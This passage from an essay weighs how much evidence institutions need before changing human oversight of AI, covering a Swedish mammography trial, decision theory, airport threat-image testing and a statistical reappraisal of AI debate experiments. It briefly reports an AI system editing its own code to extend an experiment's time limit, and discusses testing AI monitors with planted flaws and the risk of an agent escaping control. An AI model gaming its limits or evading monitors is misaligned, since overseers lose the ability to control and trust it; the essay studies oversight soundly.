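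They also measured interval cancers, which matter more to patients than marks on an image. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between rounds, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that goal, but it does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

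Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier reports from the same Swedish trial had found 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more detected cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). In contrast, CAD had given American clinics extra marks to check with no clear gain in detection.

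The trial supports the sceptics' view that good evidence about human–AI teams is possible. It took place in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and a false alarm means recalling a healthy woman. Random assignment removed the worry that better or worse clinics had chosen the software. But the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the sorting, or whether a clinic that normally uses one radiologist would benefit.

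The trial was also slow. The first women joined in April 2021, and the main result appeared in January 2026. At that point it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, although that headline misstates the finding. A screening programme can keep one system for years, so a trial of this length is more useful to it than to a company that often changes its AI model.

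### Objections to the experiments themselves

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green published a critique of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly could not do what the policies asked. He also argued that requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame onto the person overseeing it. Green wanted agencies to bear the burden of justifying the use of an algorithm at all and producing evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public would review and approve both before an agency went ahead.

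Green is not against experiments. He relied on them to show that oversight often fails, and his proposal calls for more of them. The legal scholar Jake Goldenfein is more critical of the method. In a 2026 abstract from Singapore, *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (ADM is automated decision-making), Goldenfein objects to drawing general findings from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". These studies treat oversight as one thing, when the law gives overseers at least three different roles:

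- a final decision-maker, such as an official who signs a refusal of benefits
- a system operator, such as a technician who runs a system and can stop it
- a supply chain input, such as a contractor who checks outputs as one stage in a longer process

The examples are only illustrations, but they show why a single experiment would not serve all three. The official needs authority to depart from the recommendation and must defend the decision to the person it affects. The contractor may never learn what happened to a flagged output. An experiment that gives everyone the same 40 summaries and a button for reporting errors leaves out these differences.

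But Goldenfein's argument is in tension with the same abstract's use of empirical studies "consistently indicating that human oversight does not improve system performance". If experiments are too artificial to show that a form of oversight works, they also seem too artificial to show that oversight in general does not work.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) of Data & Society, a US research institute, did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists evaluate AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. They concluded that an overseer needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour, and have the chance to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide only the last of these, often as a pause button, but a user who cannot tell what an agent has done does not know when to press it.

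Somebody who reads only an AI system's finished results can miss a shortcut the system took to get them. Passi and Singh recall that Sakana AI, a software company, tested a system called The AI Scientist with a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. In the insurer's experiment, the teams see only finished summaries and the files, so the experiment could not measure how well they would spot such a shortcut.

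Passi and Singh also worry that overseers may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and that they create rights to audit an agent's records after something goes wrong. In Poland's employment offices, some managers pressed advisers not to override the algorithm. An experiment on how well advisers spot bad classifications would have missed that pressure.

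Some reasons for oversight do not depend on error rates. A person who has lost a benefit may have a right to an explanation from somebody who can reverse the decision, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the official. The EU's rule that two people must verify a biometric match might similarly be worth having as a safeguard against one officer acting alone. An experiment can measure the burden of such a rule or how many false matches it stops, but it cannot establish whether people are owed it.

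Fieldwork also has limits. Findings from one laboratory are about as hard to generalize to other settings as those from a small experiment, and scientists who test agents for a living are unusual overseers. They also learn about agents by setting repeatable tasks under fixed conditions, which is a kind of experiment. And the insurer could not learn from watching people work whether discussion catches more errors than voting, because the offices that chose discussion may differ in many other ways.

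Artificial experiments can also reveal problems with the tools they test. In a reader study of CAD described by the medical news site Patient Care, radiologists working alone correctly identified 37.4% of the visible cancerous masses that the software had failed to mark. Working with the software, the same radiologists identified only 30.1% of them, presumably because a missing mark reassured them. Overall sensitivity barely changed, so a comparison of averages would have hidden this drop. Although the experiment was artificial, a clinic could have used the result to train its staff to watch for this danger.

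### Waiting is also a decision

The pandemic debate produced two good replies to the sceptics. *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, by the head of a team that does behavioural research for governments, points out that NASA can delay a rocket launch until its engineers are extremely confident, but a government in a crisis cannot put off every decision. Its choices also depend on values, public acceptance and attitudes to risk, which readiness levels don't measure.

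In *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets*, Białek, Kowal and colleagues compare a weak study with the intuition policymakers would otherwise follow, which can also backfire. They add that failed replications in psychology usually find no effect rather than the opposite effect. In a set of 194 replications, significant results in the original direction outnumbered those in the opposite direction by 25 to 1. On this view, an institution that acts on a wrong finding will usually lose little.

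That is reassuring about the direction of an effect, but a practice with no effect can still be wasteful or harmful. Even if CAD made no difference to how well radiologists found cancer, the health system was still paying hundreds of millions of dollars a year for it, and patients may have gone through extra biopsies. A useless review meeting also takes up hours that staff could have spent checking more cases. And a replication usually repeats a laboratory study in another laboratory, so the 25-to-1 ratio does not cover what happens when a finding is applied in a workplace. CAD did well in more than one test set before it ran into trouble in clinics.

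The sceptics have a weaker case for keeping existing practice. A bank that demands level 7 evidence for a new review procedure has probably never tested its old one. If only new procedures have to meet that standard, the old one will stay in use however bad it is. The bank can fairly reply that its staff know the old procedure and have learned some of its faults, and that any change costs money. But errors that nobody catches leave no record, so staff may know less about the faults than they think. An institution about to use AI agents for the first time may have no old procedure to defend.

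Waiting for a trial can also harm patients. If the Swedish result holds elsewhere, some women who went through ordinary screening between 2021 and 2026 had cancers that AI support would have found earlier. But if American insurers had insisted on a comparable trial before paying for CAD, they might have spared other women unnecessary biopsies. Nobody could have known beforehand, in either case, whether the mistake was waiting or going ahead.

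A review in *Nature* later checked the pandemic recommendations. It found evidence on 18 of the 19 claims in the April 2020 paper and support for 16. Collins (2023) discusses the review sceptically in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*. The result is weaker support for acting early than it looks, because several of the reviewers had also written the original paper and some of the claims were broad, such as that culture and political polarisation would affect how well policies worked. More specific advice on messages did less well. Telling people that a measure would benefit them, or would protect others, had no clear effect. Advice on whether a review team should discuss or vote is closer to these specific claims than to the broad ones.

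## The case for matching the evidence to the decision

Institutions can set the standard of evidence for a decision by considering how much harm a mistake would do, how easily they could undo the change, and how soon better evidence could arrive. Requiring the same evidence for a rating form that staff can drop after a month and for a law that binds thousands of organisations would make the decision on the form too slow or the decision on the law too hasty. Readiness levels grade the evidence, but a manager still has to judge which grade is good enough for each decision.

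### The cost of each mistake

An institution can adopt a new procedure that is no better, or it can keep the old one when the new one is better. *A decision-theoretic approach to Bayesian clinical trial design* gives each mistake its own cost. Call the cost of wrongly adopting A and the cost of wrongly keeping K, and let p be the chance that the new procedure is better. Adopting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and keeping the old procedure has an expected cost of p × K. Adopting is cheaper when

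p > A / (A + K).

If wrongly adopting a team design would be as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, any chance above 50% that the design helps is enough to adopt it. If wrongly adopting it would be nine times as harmful, the institution should be more than 90% sure that it helps.

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski objects that significance tests put the burden of proof on the new policy whatever the stakes, and that their error rates measure how often a choice is wrong but not how much harm it does. In *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019), he argues that people should choose treatments using decision theory instead of significance tests. One simple alternative is to pick whichever option had the better average result in the trial. In *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*,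 that rule came much closer to the best achievable results for patients than rules based on significance tests did. But it ignores anything people knew before the trial, which can matter a great deal when the trial is small.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses single overseers to check its AI system's outputs, and a study finds that panels catch more errors, by 10 percentage points. The standard error is 8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 26. A manager who insists on statistical significance would keep the single overseers, while one who chooses the option with the better average would switch to panels.

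Before the study, the company also expected the effects of changes like this to centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 4 points. Statisticians call this expectation a prior. Under this prior, about two changes in three have an effect between −4 and 4 points, and about one in 160 brings an improvement of 10 points or more.

To combine the prior with the study, the company weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

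- The prior has a precision of 1/4² = 0.0625.
- The study has a precision of 1/8² = 0.0156.
- The study's share of the total is 0.0156/0.0781, or 20%.
- The combined estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points.
- Its standard deviation is √(1/0.0781), or about 3.6 points.

If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 71% chance that panels help at all. The estimate also depends on the study being unbiased, and a company that suspects bias should give the study less weight.

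Panels also take up the time of extra people who could be checking more cases on their own. If that checking would do as much good as a 3-point improvement, the expected net gain from panels is 2 − 3 = −1 point, so the company shouldn't adopt them yet.

The company might still want more evidence. There is about a 39% chance that panels are worth more than they cost, and in those cases their benefit exceeds their cost by 2.5 points on average. A company that could learn the true effect would adopt panels only in those cases, and would gain an average of 0.39 × 2.5, or about 1 point, over never adopting them. This is the value of perfect information, and no study of the question can be worth more. If the AI system makes 5,000 errors a year, one point is 50 errors caught. A second study with a standard error of 4 points would need roughly four times as many participants as the first and would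 be worth about half a point. Manski warns that planners who treat an uncertain estimate as exact won't see any value in further research.

That half point is a yearly figure, so the timing of the result matters. If the study takes 18 months and the company expects to replace the whole system after two years, the company will have only six months to use the result.

The next table shows how the decision changes with the prior and the cost. The study is the same in every row.

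| Prior: centre and standard deviation | Cost of panels | Combined estimate | Chance that panels help | Expected gain after cost | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 71% | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 and 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 71% | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 and 4 | 5 | 2.0 | 71% | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 62% | −2.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 81% | +2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 4.4 | 89% | +1.4 | 0.8 |

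If panels must produce a gain of more than 3 points to justify their use, and the prior is centred on zero, they become worthwhile once the prior's standard deviation exceeds about 5.2. Someone who thinks large effects are fairly common can reasonably adopt panels on the basis of a study that leaves a colleague unconvinced. In the row with the widest prior, the company should adopt panels and keep measuring their effect, because further research is most valuable there.

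Reversibility can matter even more than the estimate. Take the row where panels cost 1 point, and suppose a trial will reveal the true effect in a year and the company is planning for ten years. If it adopts panels now and can never drop them, it expects to gain 1 point a year, or 10 in total. If it waits for the trial, it gains nothing in the first year but expects about 2 points in each of the other nine, or about 18 in total, because it will adopt panels only if the trial shows they are worth having. If it can adopt panels now and drop them later, it expects nearly 19. The same evidence therefore favours adopting a reversible change at once and delaying a permanent one.

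### Splitting the cases

*Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) recommends the minimax regret rule for institutions that cannot agree on a prior. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, using only a best case and a worst case.

Suppose the company knows only that panels change the detection rate by between −5 and 15 points. After subtracting the cost of 3 points, the net effect is between −8 and 12. The maximum regret is 8 points if the company sends every case to a panel and 12 if it sends none. Manski's formula gives panels a share of cases equal to the largest possible gain divided by the width of the range, here 12/20, or 60%. If the net effect is 12, the company misses 12 points on the 40% of cases it didn't send to panels. If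 the net effect is −8, it loses 8 points on the 60% it did send. The regret is 4.8 points either way.

Manski illustrates the idea with an invented fatal disease and two treatments, only one of which works. Giving every patient the same treatment saves all of them or none, while splitting them evenly between the two saves half for certain. If a second wave of patients falls ill, doctors will know how to treat them.

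In a more realistic example, a school district considers adding a summer programme before high school. Pupils on the usual curriculum complete 2.7 of the four grades on average. Nobody knows how pupils in the programme will do, so their average could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The formula puts (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils in the programme. After a year, 90% of them have completed the first grade, which narrows the range to 0.9 to 3.9 and raises the share to 40%. As later results come in, the share rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when the programme's average turns out to be 3.1 grades.

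For the company, minimax regret sends 60% of cases to panels, while the earlier calculation sends none. They differ because minimax regret treats a 15-point improvement as an ordinary possibility, though past experience suggests it is very unlikely. A company with a decent record of similar changes should use that record. Splitting cases also means running two procedures side by side, and Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, makes an exception when fixed costs are large.

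### Four decisions

The table below applies this reasoning to four changes that an institution might base on research into oversight teams.

| Decision | If it is a mistake | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A changed rating form | Staff lose a few hours and restore the old form | One small study, or a good argument and a quick check for new problems |
| A larger panel in one unit | One unit works less efficiently for some months | One small study that leaves a real chance of a worthwhile gain, and a plan to measure the result |
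| A company-wide rule on who sits on panels | Hiring, training and careers adjust to a useless rule | Randomised comparisons in several units, with false alarms and costs counted |
| A legal requirement | Many different organisations bear the cost until lawmakers change it | Repeated trials in real workplaces with different AI systems, pooled in a careful meta-analysis |

The larger panel is worth trying in one unit even though the company's estimates imply an expected loss from adopting panels. Suppose the unit handles a tenth of the company's cases and sends half of them to panels. The expected loss of 1 point then applies to 5% of cases, which averages 0.05 points across the company. If the trial has a standard error of 4 points, its result is worth about half a point a year once the company can apply it everywhere, which outweighs the expected loss from the trial.

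A rule on composition needs stronger evidence partly because the prior is tighter. Pooled research on team diversity finds effects close to zero on average, so one favourable study should move the estimate only slightly, much as in the row with a standard deviation of 2. It also matters whether the rule requires mixed panels or only allows them. A trial that assigns teams to mixed or unmixed panels shows what happens when the company requires mixed panels, but managers who are allowed to choose may use them for the wrong cases. Manski illustrates the problem with a well-known preschool experiment, in which 67% of children in the programme later graduated from high school, compared with 49% of the others. If families could choose, and nobody knew how they would choose or how each child would respond, the graduation rate could be anywhere from 16% to 100%.

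Lawmakers considering a legal requirement also need to know whether it would work in small firms as well as large ones, and whether it would improve on what organisations would do without it.

### Testing while the work goes on

An institution can collect much of this evidence during ordinary work. For example, a company can introduce a change in stages, drawing lots to decide which offices go first and using the offices still waiting as the comparison. If the AI system is updated halfway through, the update affects both groups. But a company with ten offices has only ten units to compare, however many cases they handle.

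Assigning individual cases at random gives far more comparisons. A computer sends each claims summary to either one overseer or a panel, in the same office and the same week. However, people who learn something on a panel may then use it when working alone. A company with several procedures to choose from can also run the experiment in waves. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, designed a way to assign cases in each wave that aims to find the best option rather than measure every option precisely.

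Under random assignment, two people with identical claims may get different scrutiny. Manski replies that both had the same chance of each procedure beforehand, and that societies already accept random selection for tax audits and jury service. His reply is persuasive while nobody knows which procedure is better, but it gets weaker as the results come in.

Neither method shows which outputs were wrong. For that, the company can plant known errors and remove them before they affect a customer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, started from a list of 62 types of error and planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting an essential clause. It did not count false alarms. An insurer could also use deletions to test whether overseers notice omissions.

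If overseers catch about 70% of planted errors, measuring the difference between two procedures with a standard error of 2 points takes roughly 1,050 planted errors under each. An insurer that handles 1,000 summaries a day and plants errors in 2% of them would need about five months. In the worked example, such a test would be worth about 0.8 points a year, most of the value of perfect information. If results vary a lot between overseers, the test will take longer.

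### Fictional weapons at the airport

Airports have planted errors in this way for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US aviation regulator was introducing software to insert images of guns and other threats into baggage X-rays and record how screeners responded. The method, called threat image projection, typically adds a fictional item to 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener must re-inspect the bag without it. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few fictional items must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

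Planting fictional images of threats probably also keeps screeners more alert, because people are worse at spotting things that seldom appear, and real bombs almost never do. An AI company that planted errors for only a month might therefore measure better oversight than it has for the rest of the year.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Screeners each needed about 100 images for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals call for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. By the formula behind these figures, ten planted images give a reliability of only about 0.2, so a company should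 not rank its overseers on a handful of planted errors.

Over four years the screeners' scores rose and the test became less informative. Once most people catch nearly everything, their scores hardly differ, and by the last six months the test needed 189 images to reach 0.7. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images as the average score approaches 90%.

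They also compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on the fictional images also did better on the real items, so the scores are useful. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener will stop 90% of weapons. The data also lacked a usable count of false alarms.

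Part of the gap may come from unrealistic images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34% looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. A screener could learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. Similarly, if errors are planted clumsily in a claims summary, overseers could learn to look for signs of planting instead of real errors.

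AI companies could run tests like the airports'. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws in AI agents' work, such as a code change that opens a hidden way into a system, and reporting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They also suggest giving senior staff flawed proposals to see whether the staff override them. Besides airports, they cite clinical laboratories, which must analyse patients' samples alongside others whose known results are withheld from them. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

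Such a test would be slow now. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50. If the company planted a flaw in one of every 25 transcripts that reach a person, 100 tests would take almost a year. Planting flaws earlier in the process would mostly test the AI monitors, because so few would reach a reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues also expect the results to look better than real performance, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

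### Tests of oversight under the AI Act

While the AI Act was still a draft, an article in The Parliament Magazine proposed making randomised trials of human oversight part of conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The trials would show whether people can use a system's good advice and reject its bad advice. The article argued that if oversight could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. Article 14 as adopted does not require such a trial.

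Checklists may fill the gap. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers, such as who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place and whether the overseers have adequate training. An ineffective arrangement can pass such a checklist, but filling in paperwork can also expose faults. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their own template for a hiring system, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. A planted-error test would have given a low score but not shown why.

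Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment if the checklist gives no clear answer. They worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that the uncertainty will be hardest on small businesses. Scaling the test to the risk would help. A small employer could test its overseers on a few dozen planted errors supplied by the system's provider, enough to reveal an arrangement that catches almost nothing. It would be reasonable to require the police to run a full trial before relying on face matching. Some of the errors the Act is meant to prevent are harder to plant, because people disagree about what counts as an unfair decision.

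### Objections

A manager who wants panels can choose a prior that favours them. Companies can make this harder by writing the prior down before they see the study, basing it on pooled results from earlier research, and showing how the decision changes under other priors. If the decision depends on whether the prior's standard deviation is 4 or 6, people can argue about that openly. Methods that don't use a prior have the same problem. Under minimax regret, lowering the assumed best case for panels from 15 points to 5 cuts their share of cases from 60% to 20%. A manager who relies on a significance test has also made a judgement about how to weigh the two mistakes, usually without stating it.

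Rare disasters are a more serious difficulty. If a company tries lighter oversight on 10,000 cases and nothing terrible happens, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as one in 3,300 at the usual 95% confidence level, which is no reassurance if the disaster could kill people. Planted disasters can show whether overseers would recognise a kind of failure that somebody has thought of, but not how often it will occur or what unimagined failures look like. Splitting the cases between procedures doesn't contain the damage either. Manski accepts that his approach fails for carbon emissions, because firms under different rules still share one atmosphere. An AI agent that escapes control under the lighter procedure could likewise harm people who had no part in the trial. For such risks, a company has to rely on engineering arguments and wide safety margins, and it should not loosen oversight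 because a trial went smoothly.

Finally, temporary rules tend to become permanent. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although many airports would find longer sessions practical. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deference to existing policy can keep a society from learning whether an alternative is better. A provisional rule receives that deference as soon as it is in place.

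A company can set an end date for the rule and decide in advance what result would make it drop the rule. It can also keep handling one case in 20 under the old procedure, so it always has a comparison. If it doubts that anyone will act on the comparison, it should treat the rule as permanent from the start and require the evidence it would want for a permanent rule.

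## How much a small sample can show

An institution that weighs evidence this way must still estimate how far a study's result could be from the truth. The most direct evidence on whether people overseeing AI should vote or talk comes from Carro and colleagues, who reported five experiments with 507 people in October 2026. Some of the paper's conclusions are well supported, but others go further than samples of this size allow.

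### Five experiments and seven results

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Participants, all recruited online, chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In consultancy, the comparison procedure, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and the participant could ask it questions.

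Some participants then discussed the question in a chat room, either with other people or with two AI judges. According to an appendix, the researchers simulated voting afterwards by putting people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counting their answers as votes. This gave 72 groups, or 216 people, from three of the experiments. In confidence-weighted voting, a more confident person's answer counts for more.

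| What people did | Sample | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and judged alone | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Questioned one AI consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
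| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

The p-values include a correction for the number of tests, which raises several of them to 1.0. The five samples in the table add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the paper's total.

The gain in the third row came before the discussion, though it is easy to misread as an effect of it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% when participants had only read the debate, and was 62.2% after they discussed it.

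### Is a vote better than one person?

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting gives the largest gains of any group method. Voting weighted by confidence had the highest accuracy, with 47 of the 72 groups right. Plain majority voting got 45 right, a difference of two groups.

A company deciding whether to pay for panels needs to compare a panel with one person. People who read a debate and judged alone were right 57.6% of the time, 7.7 points below the weighted groups. The standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points, so the groups' true advantage could plausibly be from −7 to 23 points. This calculation treats the groups and the individuals as separate samples, although some of the same people are in both. People in the discussion experiment were right 63.0% of the time on their own, only about 2 points below the weighted groups, which need three people per decision.

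The gain from voting looks so large partly because majority voting magnifies the voters' tendency to be right or wrong, as it did for the eleven jurors. If three people vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The 216 people in the voting groups improved by 13 points individually. If they went from 45% to 58%, their majorities would go from 42.5% to 61.9%, a gain of 19.4 points, which is the gain in the paper for plain voting. Voting would then have made the groups slightly less accurate than their members before the debate and slightly more accurate afterwards, and the before-and-after gain includes both effects. The benefit of voting once everyone has read the debate would be only the 4 points between 58% and 61.9%.

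The voting result has the same p-value as the result for individuals, but it reuses many of their answers, so it isn't a second confirmation that debate works. Sorting the same people into different groups of three would also change the figures somewhat, and the paper reports only one set of groups.

A group's membership affected its accuracy far more than its method of counting votes did. The researchers asked participants beforehand about each technology in general, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 86% of the time in groups where most members had started with the right general belief, and 44% of the time in groups where most had started with the wrong one.

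### Comparing p-values

The p-value is .028 for weighted voting and .118 for the discussion experiment. It would be a mistake to conclude from these p-values that voting works and discussion doesn't. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, and Hal Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, gives an example of two equally precise experiments with p-values of .2 and .005. The first seems to have found nothing and the second a clear effect, but measured in standard errors, their estimates are 1.3 and 2.8. These differ by 1.5, and the standard error of that difference is 1.4, so chance could easily explain it.

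The manager should compare the two procedures directly. Weighted groups were right 65.3% of the time, and people who had discussed the question were right 62.2% of the time. The difference is about 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.

Three of the experiments include a step where a person reads a debate and then answers alone. The gains at that step were 16.3, 11.0 and 3.8 points. Only the largest is significant after the correction, though by a standard test on the same counts, the 11-point gain would also have been significant without it. The largest and smallest gains differ by 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 7.3, so all three could be estimates of a single true effect. Across the three experiments, 58 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way, for an average gain of 10 points with a 95% interval from about 5 to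 16.

This pooled result is good evidence that reading a debate helped these people with these questions, but the gain is much smaller than the 16 points in the paper's abstract. The 92 people behind that figure started at 41.3%, which is below chance, so some of them would have improved just by guessing again.

The comparison with consultancy also holds up fairly well. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate and fell by 2.5 with consultancy, a difference of 18.8 points with a standard error of about 8.8. That difference would be significant before any correction, but the confidence interval is wide, from roughly 2 to 36 points. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on the 100-point scale, although they weren't right any more often.

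The experiment is more informative about discussion than its p-value suggests, because the same people answered before and after talking. Of the 127, six changed to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If everyone's answers had been independent, the 95% interval for the effect of discussion would run from about −6 to 5 percentage points. The true interval is somewhat wider because people in the same chat room influenced each other, but a large benefit from this kind of discussion is still unlikely.

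However, the discussions lasted only three to ten minutes, and everyone in a room had read the same debate, so members probably had less to learn from each other than in the insurer's case with the obscure exclusion clause.

### Finding no difference

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate transfers to related questions. In this experiment, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same technology. For example, someone who had read about the American ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

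Accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, with an interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The argument for transfer is mainly that this is close to the 57.6% accuracy of people who answered about the claim they had read about. But the interval for the difference between these two figures is −15.0 to 13.3 points. The whole benefit of reading a debate is about 10 points, so the data are compatible with both complete transfer and no transfer.

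A study can support the claim that two results are about equal only if its confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out differences that matter. The Swedish mammography trial did this by setting in advance how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable. Here, an interval of 5 points either side would require about 750 people in each condition instead of about 90.

### Panels of AI judges

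The researchers also tested panels made up only of AI models, which produced most of the paper's more than 75,000 AI judgements. They told each AI judge to start from either the correct or the incorrect general belief about the technology. Uniform panels used only Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew judges from five models made by three companies and gave each judge an invented demographic profile, with traits such as religion, gender and politics.

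After discussion, the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The gap between those changes was 8.9 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. With three-judge panels, the gap was 4.1 points and not significant.

It is unclear why the diverse panels did better. They differed from the uniform ones in both models and identities, and Carro and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. Some models may also be better judges, which could help a panel regardless of its diversity. Diverse seven-judge panels were already about 11 points ahead before they read a debate. When judging alone from an incorrect starting belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Putting Gemini on a panel might therefore help even if all seven judges were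 Gemini. Researchers could test this by comparing mixed panels with uniform panels of each of the five models. Whether mixed teams of people do better is a separate question with its own evidence.

The abstract also suggests that incorrect positions could be more persuasive than correct ones. In uniform three-judge panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and an incorrect one 17.7%. The p-value for that difference is .55 after correction.

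### Errors of size and sign

Suppose a new procedure really does raise the accuracy of panels from 60% to 65%, which many institutions would be glad to have. A researcher assigns 72 panels to the old procedure and 72 to the new one, and each panel judges one case. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/72 + 0.65 × 0.35/72) ≈ 0.081,

or 8.1 points. To be significant, the observed difference has to be about 1.96 times that, or 16 points. The true difference is 5 points, so the study will reach significance less than 10% of the time. When it does, the estimate will be at least three times too large.

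In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two ways a significant result can mislead. A Type M error is an error of magnitude, measured by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the true effect. A Type S error is a significant result with the wrong sign, such as one that favours the worse procedure. The next table shows both for the same true improvement of 5 points.

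| Panels per procedure | Power | Smallest significant difference | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 9% | 16 points | 3.9 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% | 9.5 points | 2.4 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 37% | 6 points | 1.6 | under 0.1% |
| 1,470 | 80% | 3.5 points | 1.1 | practically none |

Reaching the usual 80% power takes about 1,470 three-person panels per procedure, or 8,820 people across two procedures. Few institutions could recruit that many. But 72 panels per procedure would detect a true improvement of 20 points about three times in four, so a small study is a reasonable way to look for a very large effect.

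Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants for adequate power. They assumed what psychologists call a medium effect, which is a difference of about 25 percentage points in a simple comparison of two procedures with accuracy near 50%. A study can meet such a target and still have little chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

Researchers can increase power without recruiting more panels by giving each panel more cases. If each of the 72 panels judged 20 cases, each procedure would have 1,440 decisions. Decisions by the same panel resemble each other, so with a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the 1,440 decisions would provide as much information as about 740 decisions from separate panels. Power would rise from 9% to about 50%. But people may learn from one case to the next, which is why Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate.

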